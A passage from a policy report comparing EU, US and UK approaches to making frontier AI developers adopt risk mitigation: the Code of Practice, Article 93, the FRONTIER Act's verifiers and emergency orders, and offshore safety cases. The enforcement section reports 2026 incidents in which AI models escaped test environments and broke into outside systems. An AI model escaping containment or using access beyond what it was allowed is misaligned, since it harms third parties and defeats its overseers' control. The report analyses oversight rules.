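2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
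3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

It also runs lighter tests during development, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework, such as a given amount of training compute.

In the Model Report, the developer must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail, which makes the report similar to a safety case. The report must contain all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can check the developer's interpretation. The developer must also describe the limits of its safeguards and attach the reports of outside evaluators, or explain why it used none. The AI Office receives all this unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.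 That exception may matter for American developers, since the US government's benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified.

| Document or event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Framework | Final within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release; AI Office gets access within five business days |
| Review of the framework | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt that it is adequate |
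| Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
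| Final incident report | 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident |

The developer in the earlier example discovers a biological weapons risk on March 1 and wants to release its model on April 1. Under the Code, it would have to finalize its framework by March 18 and repeat its assessment with the new filter in place before the release. But the AI Office might not see the Model Report until April 1, and the full version could arrive about three weeks later. The Code sets no waiting period and does not require the office to reply. In practice, the developer would only be notifying the office, although officials would receive far more evidence than in California.

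### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

The developer makes this decision by its own criteria. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. In its framework, the developer lists the safeguards each tier requires and explains why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. When applying the tiers, it must leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later, or users get around the safeguards. The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

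The Code improves on the vague risk tolerances in the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI graded, because signatories must say how they would measure a term like "severe". But the Code does not say how much residual risk is too much, so a developer could define its tiers precisely, set them at the wrong level and still follow the procedure.

Some of the Code's benchmarks also depend on the industry itself. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers of such models accept as the best methods. The Code often asks for the stricter "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. However, a developer can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long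 as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This spares developers from repeating tests on minor models, but it treats past releases as acceptable by default.

The developer must also describe in its framework whether and how input from outsiders, "including governments", influences the decision to go ahead, and must state in the Model Report whether such input influenced the decision in the particular case. It therefore does not have to consult a government or any other outsider, but it must disclose whether it did.

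The Commission can later disagree with the developer's conclusion. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The Commission appointed outside experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they describe themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The chairs of the three groups behind the safety chapter were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite developers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other industry groups "may support the process".

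That difference in standing caused conflict. The drafters collected comments through surveys and working groups, but they also held separate workshops for developers. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in 2025 that the workshops gave the largest AI companies privileged access to the people writing the rules. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so some separate contact was probably unavoidable. The objection is stronger where the companies wanted looser obligations rather than technical accuracy.

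The text partly supports both sides. Article 56 calls for performance indicators "as appropriate", which would let the Commission compare developers on fixed measures. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and said not to expect any in the final version, though the drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. On the other hand, CSET considers that the safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice, and one of the largest developers rejected the Code. Determining how much the workshops changed would require comparing successive drafts with what the companies asked for.

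Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code by July 30, 2025, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, an online account of the working groups. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Article 55 still applies to Meta, which must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Because the Commission has to assess that alternative, a company that rejects the Code may face a more open-ended official judgement than one that signs.

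The July 2026 amendment changed Article 56 in two ways. First, the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Previously the AI Office and the Board assessed this together. Second, the amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which was in the original text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can still issue common rules if there is no adequate code.

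### Article 93, clause by clause

The Commission's powers to change a developer's safeguards are in three short paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 93* gives in their current form.

Paragraph 1 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". Under point (a), it can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. Under point (b), it can ask for mitigation measures, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Under point (c), it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

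Point (a) does not mention Article 55, so on a plain reading the Commission cannot use it to demand a better mitigation plan and must evaluate the model before demanding one. Point (c) has no such condition, so it is formally easier for the Commission to request that a model be withdrawn than that its filter be improved. The requirement that every measure be necessary and appropriate should prevent the Commission from exploiting this, and the Commission can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55 itself.

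The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model under these rules. Officials can ask for the model's source code, its weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can appoint independent experts to do the work, and they can require the developer to switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. CAISI, by contrast, depends on what developers agree to give it.

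Under paragraph 2, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. The Act does not specify who attends, how long the talks last or whether anyone publishes a record. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the same dialogue earlier, before a formal request for information.

Paragraph 3 applies if, during the dialogue, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate such a risk. The Commission may then "by decision, make those commitments binding" and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies under investigation can offer to change their behaviour.

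In the imagined case, the model goes on sale on April 1, and the Commission's evaluators then easily get past the biological filter. The AI Office opens a dialogue. The developer offers to limit the model to vetted laboratories until the filter blocks an agreed share of attempts, and the Commission makes the offer binding. The developer chose the wording knowing that the Commission could otherwise order mitigation or a recall. This gives officials strong influence over the text and makes the result a true negotiated agreement.

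Article 93 still does not require a developer to draw up its plan with government. The dialogue follows a specific concern, so the developer writes the original plan itself. The resulting commitments need only cover the risk under discussion, not the rest of the framework. The Commission can skip the dialogue, reject an offer or choose a fine instead, and the developer has no right to a meeting. Article 93 also sets no standard for when an offer is good enough, and it does not require the Commission to publish the commitments or consult anyone else about them.

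Under the procedural rules, the Commission can reopen a case even after declaring that there are no further grounds for action. It can do so if the developer breaks its binding commitments, if the measures prove ineffective, if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

The structure resembles Anthropic's bargain with the Commerce Department in June, but the European version offers more legal protection. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, show it the documents they cite and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. In urgent cases, however, the same rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage. The Commission created this power in its own procedural regulation, and Articles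 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention it, so a developer that received such an order might well contest its legal basis.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to meet the duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

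Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. The requests covered how developers secure their models, let outsiders test them, and monitor them after release. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

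The office's first hard cases came from a series of accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

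OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), as summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office had asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

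Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Code gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If a developer does not report an accident, officials learn of it from the press or the victim, and any dialogue about safeguards starts late or does not happen.

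On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By that account, the Commission has not made any commitment binding on either company, and there is no public sign that it has done so for any other developer. The Article 93(3) procedure appears to be unused so far.

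### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

Both companies may have a defence, because the accidents happened during internal tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models at that stage. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over a developer's internal testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around the moment a product enters the market. Powers to restrict or recall a model make little sense when the model is not yet on the market.

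The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 partly supports this, since it lists "development" as a source of the risks that developers must mitigate. Signatories of the Code have also agreed to manage risks before release and to report serious incidents at any stage, though a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

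Whether the exemption applies may depend on which models were involved. It covers a model only before it goes on the market, and the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The exemption therefore looks weak if a developer was testing an unprotected version of a model it already sold, and much stronger if the developer had never released the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows the exemption slightly. It explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service, and that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. But a short-lived test does not clearly count as putting a system into service. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as evidence that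 the developers had failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

Whether the exemption covers a developer's tests will affect what the Commission can obtain through talks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. A developer might offer such limits as a commitment under Article 93 if it expected the Commission to impose something similar anyway. But if the exemption covers its tests, the developer can refuse, and the Commission would have to wait until the model went on sale.

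## Licensed verifiers and emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House in July 2026. The bill covers the risks of a model's internal use as well as its release, which leaves less room for dispute over whether it applies to a model that its developer is still testing. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules apply to such a model. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private verifiers, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one to assess whether its mitigation plan is good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model in an emergency.

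### From the June draft to the December revision

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the two sponsors published on June 4. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to join him. The draft, which was 269 pages long according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), also covered job training, fraud and international standards. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a reworked version of the frontier provisions as a standalone bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors.

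The table compares the July bill with the June draft as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes it.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | The new Under Secretary |
| Who must hire one | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only the very largest developers |
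| Emergency orders | None listed | Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum named; fees cover the cost of registration |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically target the development of AI models, for three years | Those on developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date |

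The House has not voted on the bill. On September 16, Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues sent House leaders a letter pressing them to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one sits in January 2027.

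By December 4, Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still in talks with Obernolte, who has not formally signed on to the new version. A rival proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require official approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which is the full form of acceptance. Another rival, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Trahan's revision may have changed other clauses of the July bill, which is the last text that both original sponsors backed.

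### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk is similar to theirs but adds help with a "cyber weapon". The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and developers in each tier must meet its duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
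|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold | A public report on each new model by the day of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published framework, a yearly audit of whether the developer follows it, regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and registration |
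| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A licensed verifier that continually assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The yearly audit in the middle tier resembles the one in Illinois. Only the verifier in the top tier has to consider whether the plan itself is good enough.

A company belongs to a tier only if it meets both the research spending and sales tests. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties, however capable its models were. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would work well if dangerous abilities always needed more computing power, but if developers learn to get the same abilities from less, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress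 could bring them back under the law.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

A verifier would test for what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The state laws and the EU's Article 55 both lack a test of whether mitigation is sufficient.

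Here is how the test might work, using invented numbers. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and, with its safeguards in place, a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3% instead, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails.

| Expected benefit | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Result |
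|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | Passes |
| $20 billion | 3% | $1 trillion | $30 billion | Fails |
| $20 billion | 0.03% | $100 trillion | $30 billion | Fails |
| $500 billion | 40% | $1 trillion | $400 billion | Passes |

In the first two rows, the result depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is above or below 2%. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. A verifier can measure how often a filter blocks dangerous questions, but it must guess how many people would try to build a weapon, how many would get past the filter and how many of those would succeed. Two careful teams could easily arrive at 1% and 3%. In the third row, where the catastrophe is larger, the break-even chance falls to 0.02%, and no known test of a model could be used to distinguish 0.02% from 0.03%.

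The last row shows a different problem, which better estimates would not fix. The test sets no upper limit on residual risk, so a sufficiently profitable or useful model could pass with a 40% chance of disaster. A verifier might refuse to pass such a model, because the bill only says that it must take probability and magnitude "into consideration" and does not tell it to multiply them. But the bill's text would give little support for that refusal.

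The test also does not require a developer to take every sensible precaution. Suppose a $50 million improvement to the filter in the first row would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $9 billion, far more than the improvement would cost, but the developer could leave it out because the model already passes.

The bill also leaves open which benefits count. If a rival's model already provides $15 billion of the $20 billion in benefits, a verifier could credit the new model with only the remaining $5 billion, and the new model would fail the test even at a 1% chance of harm. The bill does not specify whether the developer's own profits count or how to weigh deaths against money. Still, there is a real argument for considering benefits. A model that speeds up vaccine research may save more lives than it endangers, and a rule based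 only on risk would not count the harm from delaying it.

### Two layers of judgment

Under the July bill, the Under Secretary licenses the verifiers that assess developers. An organisation applying for a licence must submit its own plan, describing the benchmarks and methods it would use to assess a developer, how it would prescribe corrections and check on them, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level.

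Taken literally, that finding is very demanding, because no method of assessment can ensure that a model is safe, especially if the developer is free to ignore the result. The Under Secretary might read the requirement strictly and license nobody, or might treat it as a formality. The strict reading would also stall the scheme, because developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on the work. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, so even if licensing moved quickly, the duty to hire a verifier would probably begin about 18 months after the bill became law.

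Once licensed, a verifier has access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to narrow security rules. It must report at least every six months, and more often if, in its professional judgment, that is necessary. The Under Secretary receives each report at the same time as the developer and can order an extra assessment to check the findings, but cannot reject a developer's plan. One verifier may be licensed for a method that relies on expert estimates of probability and another for one that relies on capability thresholds, and the developer may choose between them.

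A verifier has a reason to be lenient because its client chooses it and can replace it. But the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it has verified fall short of the acceptable level, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. These rules give the verifier good reason to be strict and to put its doubts on record, whether or not anyone acts on them.

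Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it has assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would accept a job in which one mistake could cost them a trillion dollars. But immunity this broad also protects a careless verifier, so the main deterrent to carelessness would be the threat of losing its licence. The sponsors seem to have seen this danger, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent enough.

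### The 30 days after an assessment report

The steps after a verifier's report have fixed deadlines. Suppose the developer in the earlier example still plans to release its model on April 1. On March 1, its verifier reports that the biological filter is too easy to get around and recommends releasing the model only to vetted laboratories.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer and the Under Secretary both receive the report |
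| March 15 (day 14) | The developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations |
| March 22 (7 days later) | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| March 31 (day 30) | The developer sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report that includes the opinion, and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the original assessment |

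On March 15, the developer says it will improve the filter but still release the model to everyone. The verifier replies on March 22 that this is inadequate. The developer forwards the opinion to the Under Secretary on March 31 and launches the model the next morning. It has met every deadline. The Under Secretary has known about the weak filter for a month but may have learned of the developer's refusal only the day before the launch.

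The public would know even less, because the bill requires the developer to publish the assessment, with redactions, but not the verifier's opinion on the developer's response. Assessment reports and supporting materials the government holds are also exempt from freedom of information requests. Readers could therefore learn in April that a verifier had criticised the filter without learning that it had rejected the proposed repair.

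A faster procedure applies if something changes between regular reports. If a verifier decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has seven more to give an opinion. The Under Secretary must have both within 21 days of the developer receiving the report.

The developer holds this consultation-like exchange with a private company it has hired, and government only receives copies. The only consultation the bill requires by name is between the Secretary and the Under Secretary in an emergency.

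### Whether a developer must adopt the corrections

On a plain reading, the July bill does not require a developer to follow its verifier's recommendations. Section 5(p) penalizes developers for failing in duties such as hiring a verifier, giving it access, answering its report on time and publishing the results, and for material misrepresentations in the follow-up report. For very large developers, the penalties are up to $1 million per violation per day. The section does not require a developer to reach the acceptable level of mitigation, so a developer that admits it has fallen short has not broken any rule.

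Several other clauses come close to such a duty:

- Section 5(b) extends the section's "corrective action obligations" to risks from internal use, as if those obligations existed somewhere.
- Section 5(g) has the developer describe what it will do "to implement" the recommended corrections. A court could read this as assuming that it will implement them, but describing an intention is different from having a duty to form one.
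- Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary order an assessment of whether the developer has made the corrections. This would reveal a refusal without overcoming it.
- Section 5(p)(2)(B) lets the Attorney General seek an injunction to ensure compliance with "this section", which leads back to the missing duty.
- Section 3(c)(4) calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". It appears in a list of rules for verifiers, so it probably concerns their faults rather than the developers'.

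The clause on revoking licences is the clearest evidence that developers have no duty to make the corrections a verifier recommends. It protects a verifier whose client failed to make them, which means the drafters expected some developers to refuse but didn't specify what should happen to those developers.

The bill's rules on developers' own frameworks offer a promising way around the gap. Under section 4(a), a developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and violations cost up to $1 million a day, so any correction the developer writes into its framework becomes binding. Section 3(b) directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. The Under Secretary could use this power to require every framework to include a promise to adopt the verifier's corrections or hold back the model. A developer would probably challenge such a rule in court,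 arguing that Congress had considered corrections in detail and chosen not to compel them. The sponsors could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

Refusal would still have consequences for the developer. As with rejected government advice, the verifier's signed opinion could count against the developer in court, and the bill leaves states free to apply general laws that do not target AI developers. Customers and insurers might also react to the published summary. These pressures work best on developers that care about their reputation. They also work slowly, while a model can reach millions of users on the day it is released.

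### How an emergency order would work

The bill gives government much stronger powers if the danger is urgent. A verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds that the model is below the acceptable level in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. Before issuing it, the Secretary must notify the developer, hear its views and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly after serving the order. The order must describe the source of the risk, the restrictions, the criteria for lifting them and any corrective action that could remove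 the imminent risk.

Suppose the developer releases its model on April 1, and on April 10 the Secretary serves a provisional order limiting the model to vetted laboratories.

1. The developer has until April 20, ten days after service, to ask for an expedited hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
2. If the developer applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by May 20.
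3. The provisional order lapses on May 25, after 45 days, unless a final order replaces it first. The Secretary cannot simply issue another on the same facts.
4. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons. If the Secretary issues one on May 22, it lapses on August 20, after 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding.

A developer can apply at any time to have an emergency order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. A developer that breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming a slightly altered version.

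No court may review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. In the example, that means May 22 at the earliest. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but filing a case does not pause the order. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks in June, so a similar dispute under the bill could end without a judge considering it. However, Anthropic would have received a written account of the problem and a description of any available fix, neither of which Commerce's letter contained.

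The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders may extend beyond emergencies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. Under a literal reading, a model that creates such a risk today qualifies even if the catastrophe is years away. The Secretary could then use emergency orders against developers that reject their verifiers' corrections, which would supply the missing sanction for doing so. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, since Congress is unlikely to have created a 45-day emergency procedure for everyday enforcement.

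The Secretary does not weigh benefits in making this finding, so the Secretary could suspend a model that had passed its verifier's test. More troublingly, a model whose risks clearly outweighed its benefits could stay on sale if its danger was slow to develop and the courts read "imminent" narrowly.

The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed the procedure. The clause would discourage a repeat of the June letter but might not prevent one. An official who again cited foreign military intelligence could argue that the case was about exports, not catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

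### Arguments over state laws and federal standards

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, drew the most criticism. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same article said the draft would leave existing frontier laws such as Illinois's in place. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override all three state laws. DLA Piper's reading fits the official summary better, because the draft would have displaced any state law specifically targeting the development of AI models, which is almost all that the three laws cover.

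Supporters of a national rule answered that developers cannot sensibly follow fifty different ones. Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill's "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The sponsors had also narrowed the preemption, which won over some doubters. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, who had been concerned about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. AVERI works on AI auditing, so it would naturally welcome a law that requires more of it.

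The July text covers a narrower range of subjects but has no end date, so states could permanently lose the power to regulate those subjects. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosures, outside assessment or incident reports. The word "new" could spare existing state laws, or it could cover any obligation that federal law lacks, in which case Illinois's audit requirement would at least be open to challenge. A future state law requiring developers to consult officials about a mitigation plan would probably be barred under either reading, because developers would have to disclose their safeguards to the state. The July bill would not have created a federal duty to consult.

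Trahan's December revision largely concedes this point by leaving stronger state laws in place. The concession may lose Obernolte's support, since he had wanted preemption from the start and has not signed on to the new version.

Other critics thought the sponsors asked too little of developers. One safety group said the June draft did not do enough about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The emergency orders in the July bill address part of this complaint, but Hashim and colleagues still describe the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three bills now before Congress.

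The sponsors say the bill's restraint is deliberate. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill takes a "targeted approach" by focusing on a handful of companies. One backer, quoted on Capitol Releases, said that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". A modest bill with support from both parties may well pass sooner than a strict one. But the verifiers would not start work until long after enactment. For the first year and a half, the government would have to rely mostly on the emergency power, and the July bill specifies no new budget for the department that would exercise it.

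## Safety cases for offshore oil installations

An oil company operating in British waters writes its own mitigation plan, called a safety case, for each platform or drilling rig. It commits a crime if it operates the installation before the regulator has accepted that case. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a developer launch a model over its verifier's written objection. Britain has used safety cases this way since the early 1990s, so there is a record of how the system has worked, and some proposals for regulating AI borrow from it.

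### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a large North Sea production platform, restarted a pump after maintenance. Condensate, a light and highly flammable hydrocarbon, leaked through a faulty joint and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people and destroyed the platform. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety*, the crew could have prevented it cheaply by isolating the pump with a spade, a solid plate that blocks the pipe.

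Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, looked for the reasons in how the company ran the platform. Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* reports that he found no shift handover procedure, poor training, and an inadequate work permit system that staff often ignored.

The law had done little to expose such weaknesses. The Department of Energy enforced detailed rules under a 1971 act. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* argues that these rules encouraged a "compliance mentality", because a company that met each rule had little reason to study the particular dangers of its own platform. The department was also responsible for getting oil out of the ground quickly. According to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, Cullen concluded that the department's approach had held back offshore safety by "many years".

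Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately, according to Barrell (1992). Enforcement moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplace safety, which had no responsibility for oil production. Regulations made in 1992 required every installation to have a safety case, and existing installations had until November 30, 1995 to get theirs accepted. Ministers revised the regulations in 2005 and 2015.

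### What an operator must show

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They cover major accidents, which include any fire, explosion or loss of well control with significant potential to kill or seriously injure someone. Other accidents at work count as major if they kill or seriously injure five or more people. The threshold in the US state laws on frontier AI is ten times as high.

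In the safety case, the operator must demonstrate that:

- it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed how likely each accident is and how bad it would be;
- it has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control those risks in line with health and safety law;
- its management system is good enough to keep the company and its contractors within that law;
- someone sufficiently independent of the management system audits it.

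The third item resembles the mitigation section of a frontier AI framework. The fourth is the most direct response to Piper Alpha, where the company had a written permit system that did not work in practice.

The operator of a new production platform consults the regulator before seeking its acceptance. It sends the regulator a description of the design while it can still make changes. The regulator must reply with comments or state that it has none, and the operator must take any comments into account. The operator then writes the full safety case and submits it at least six months before starting work. It also appoints an independent examiner to check the equipment that safety depends on, and must record any reservations the examiner has. The regulations call this person a verifier, but the job is narrower than a verifier's under the FRONTIER Act, because the regulator judges the safety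 case as a whole.

If the regulator notifies the operator that it considers the measures insufficient, the installation is not allowed to operate. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the decision stays in force during the appeal. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the operator must follow the procedures described in it. Breaking the regulations carries up to two years in prison.

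An accepted case lasts for the life of the installation, subject to four kinds of update.

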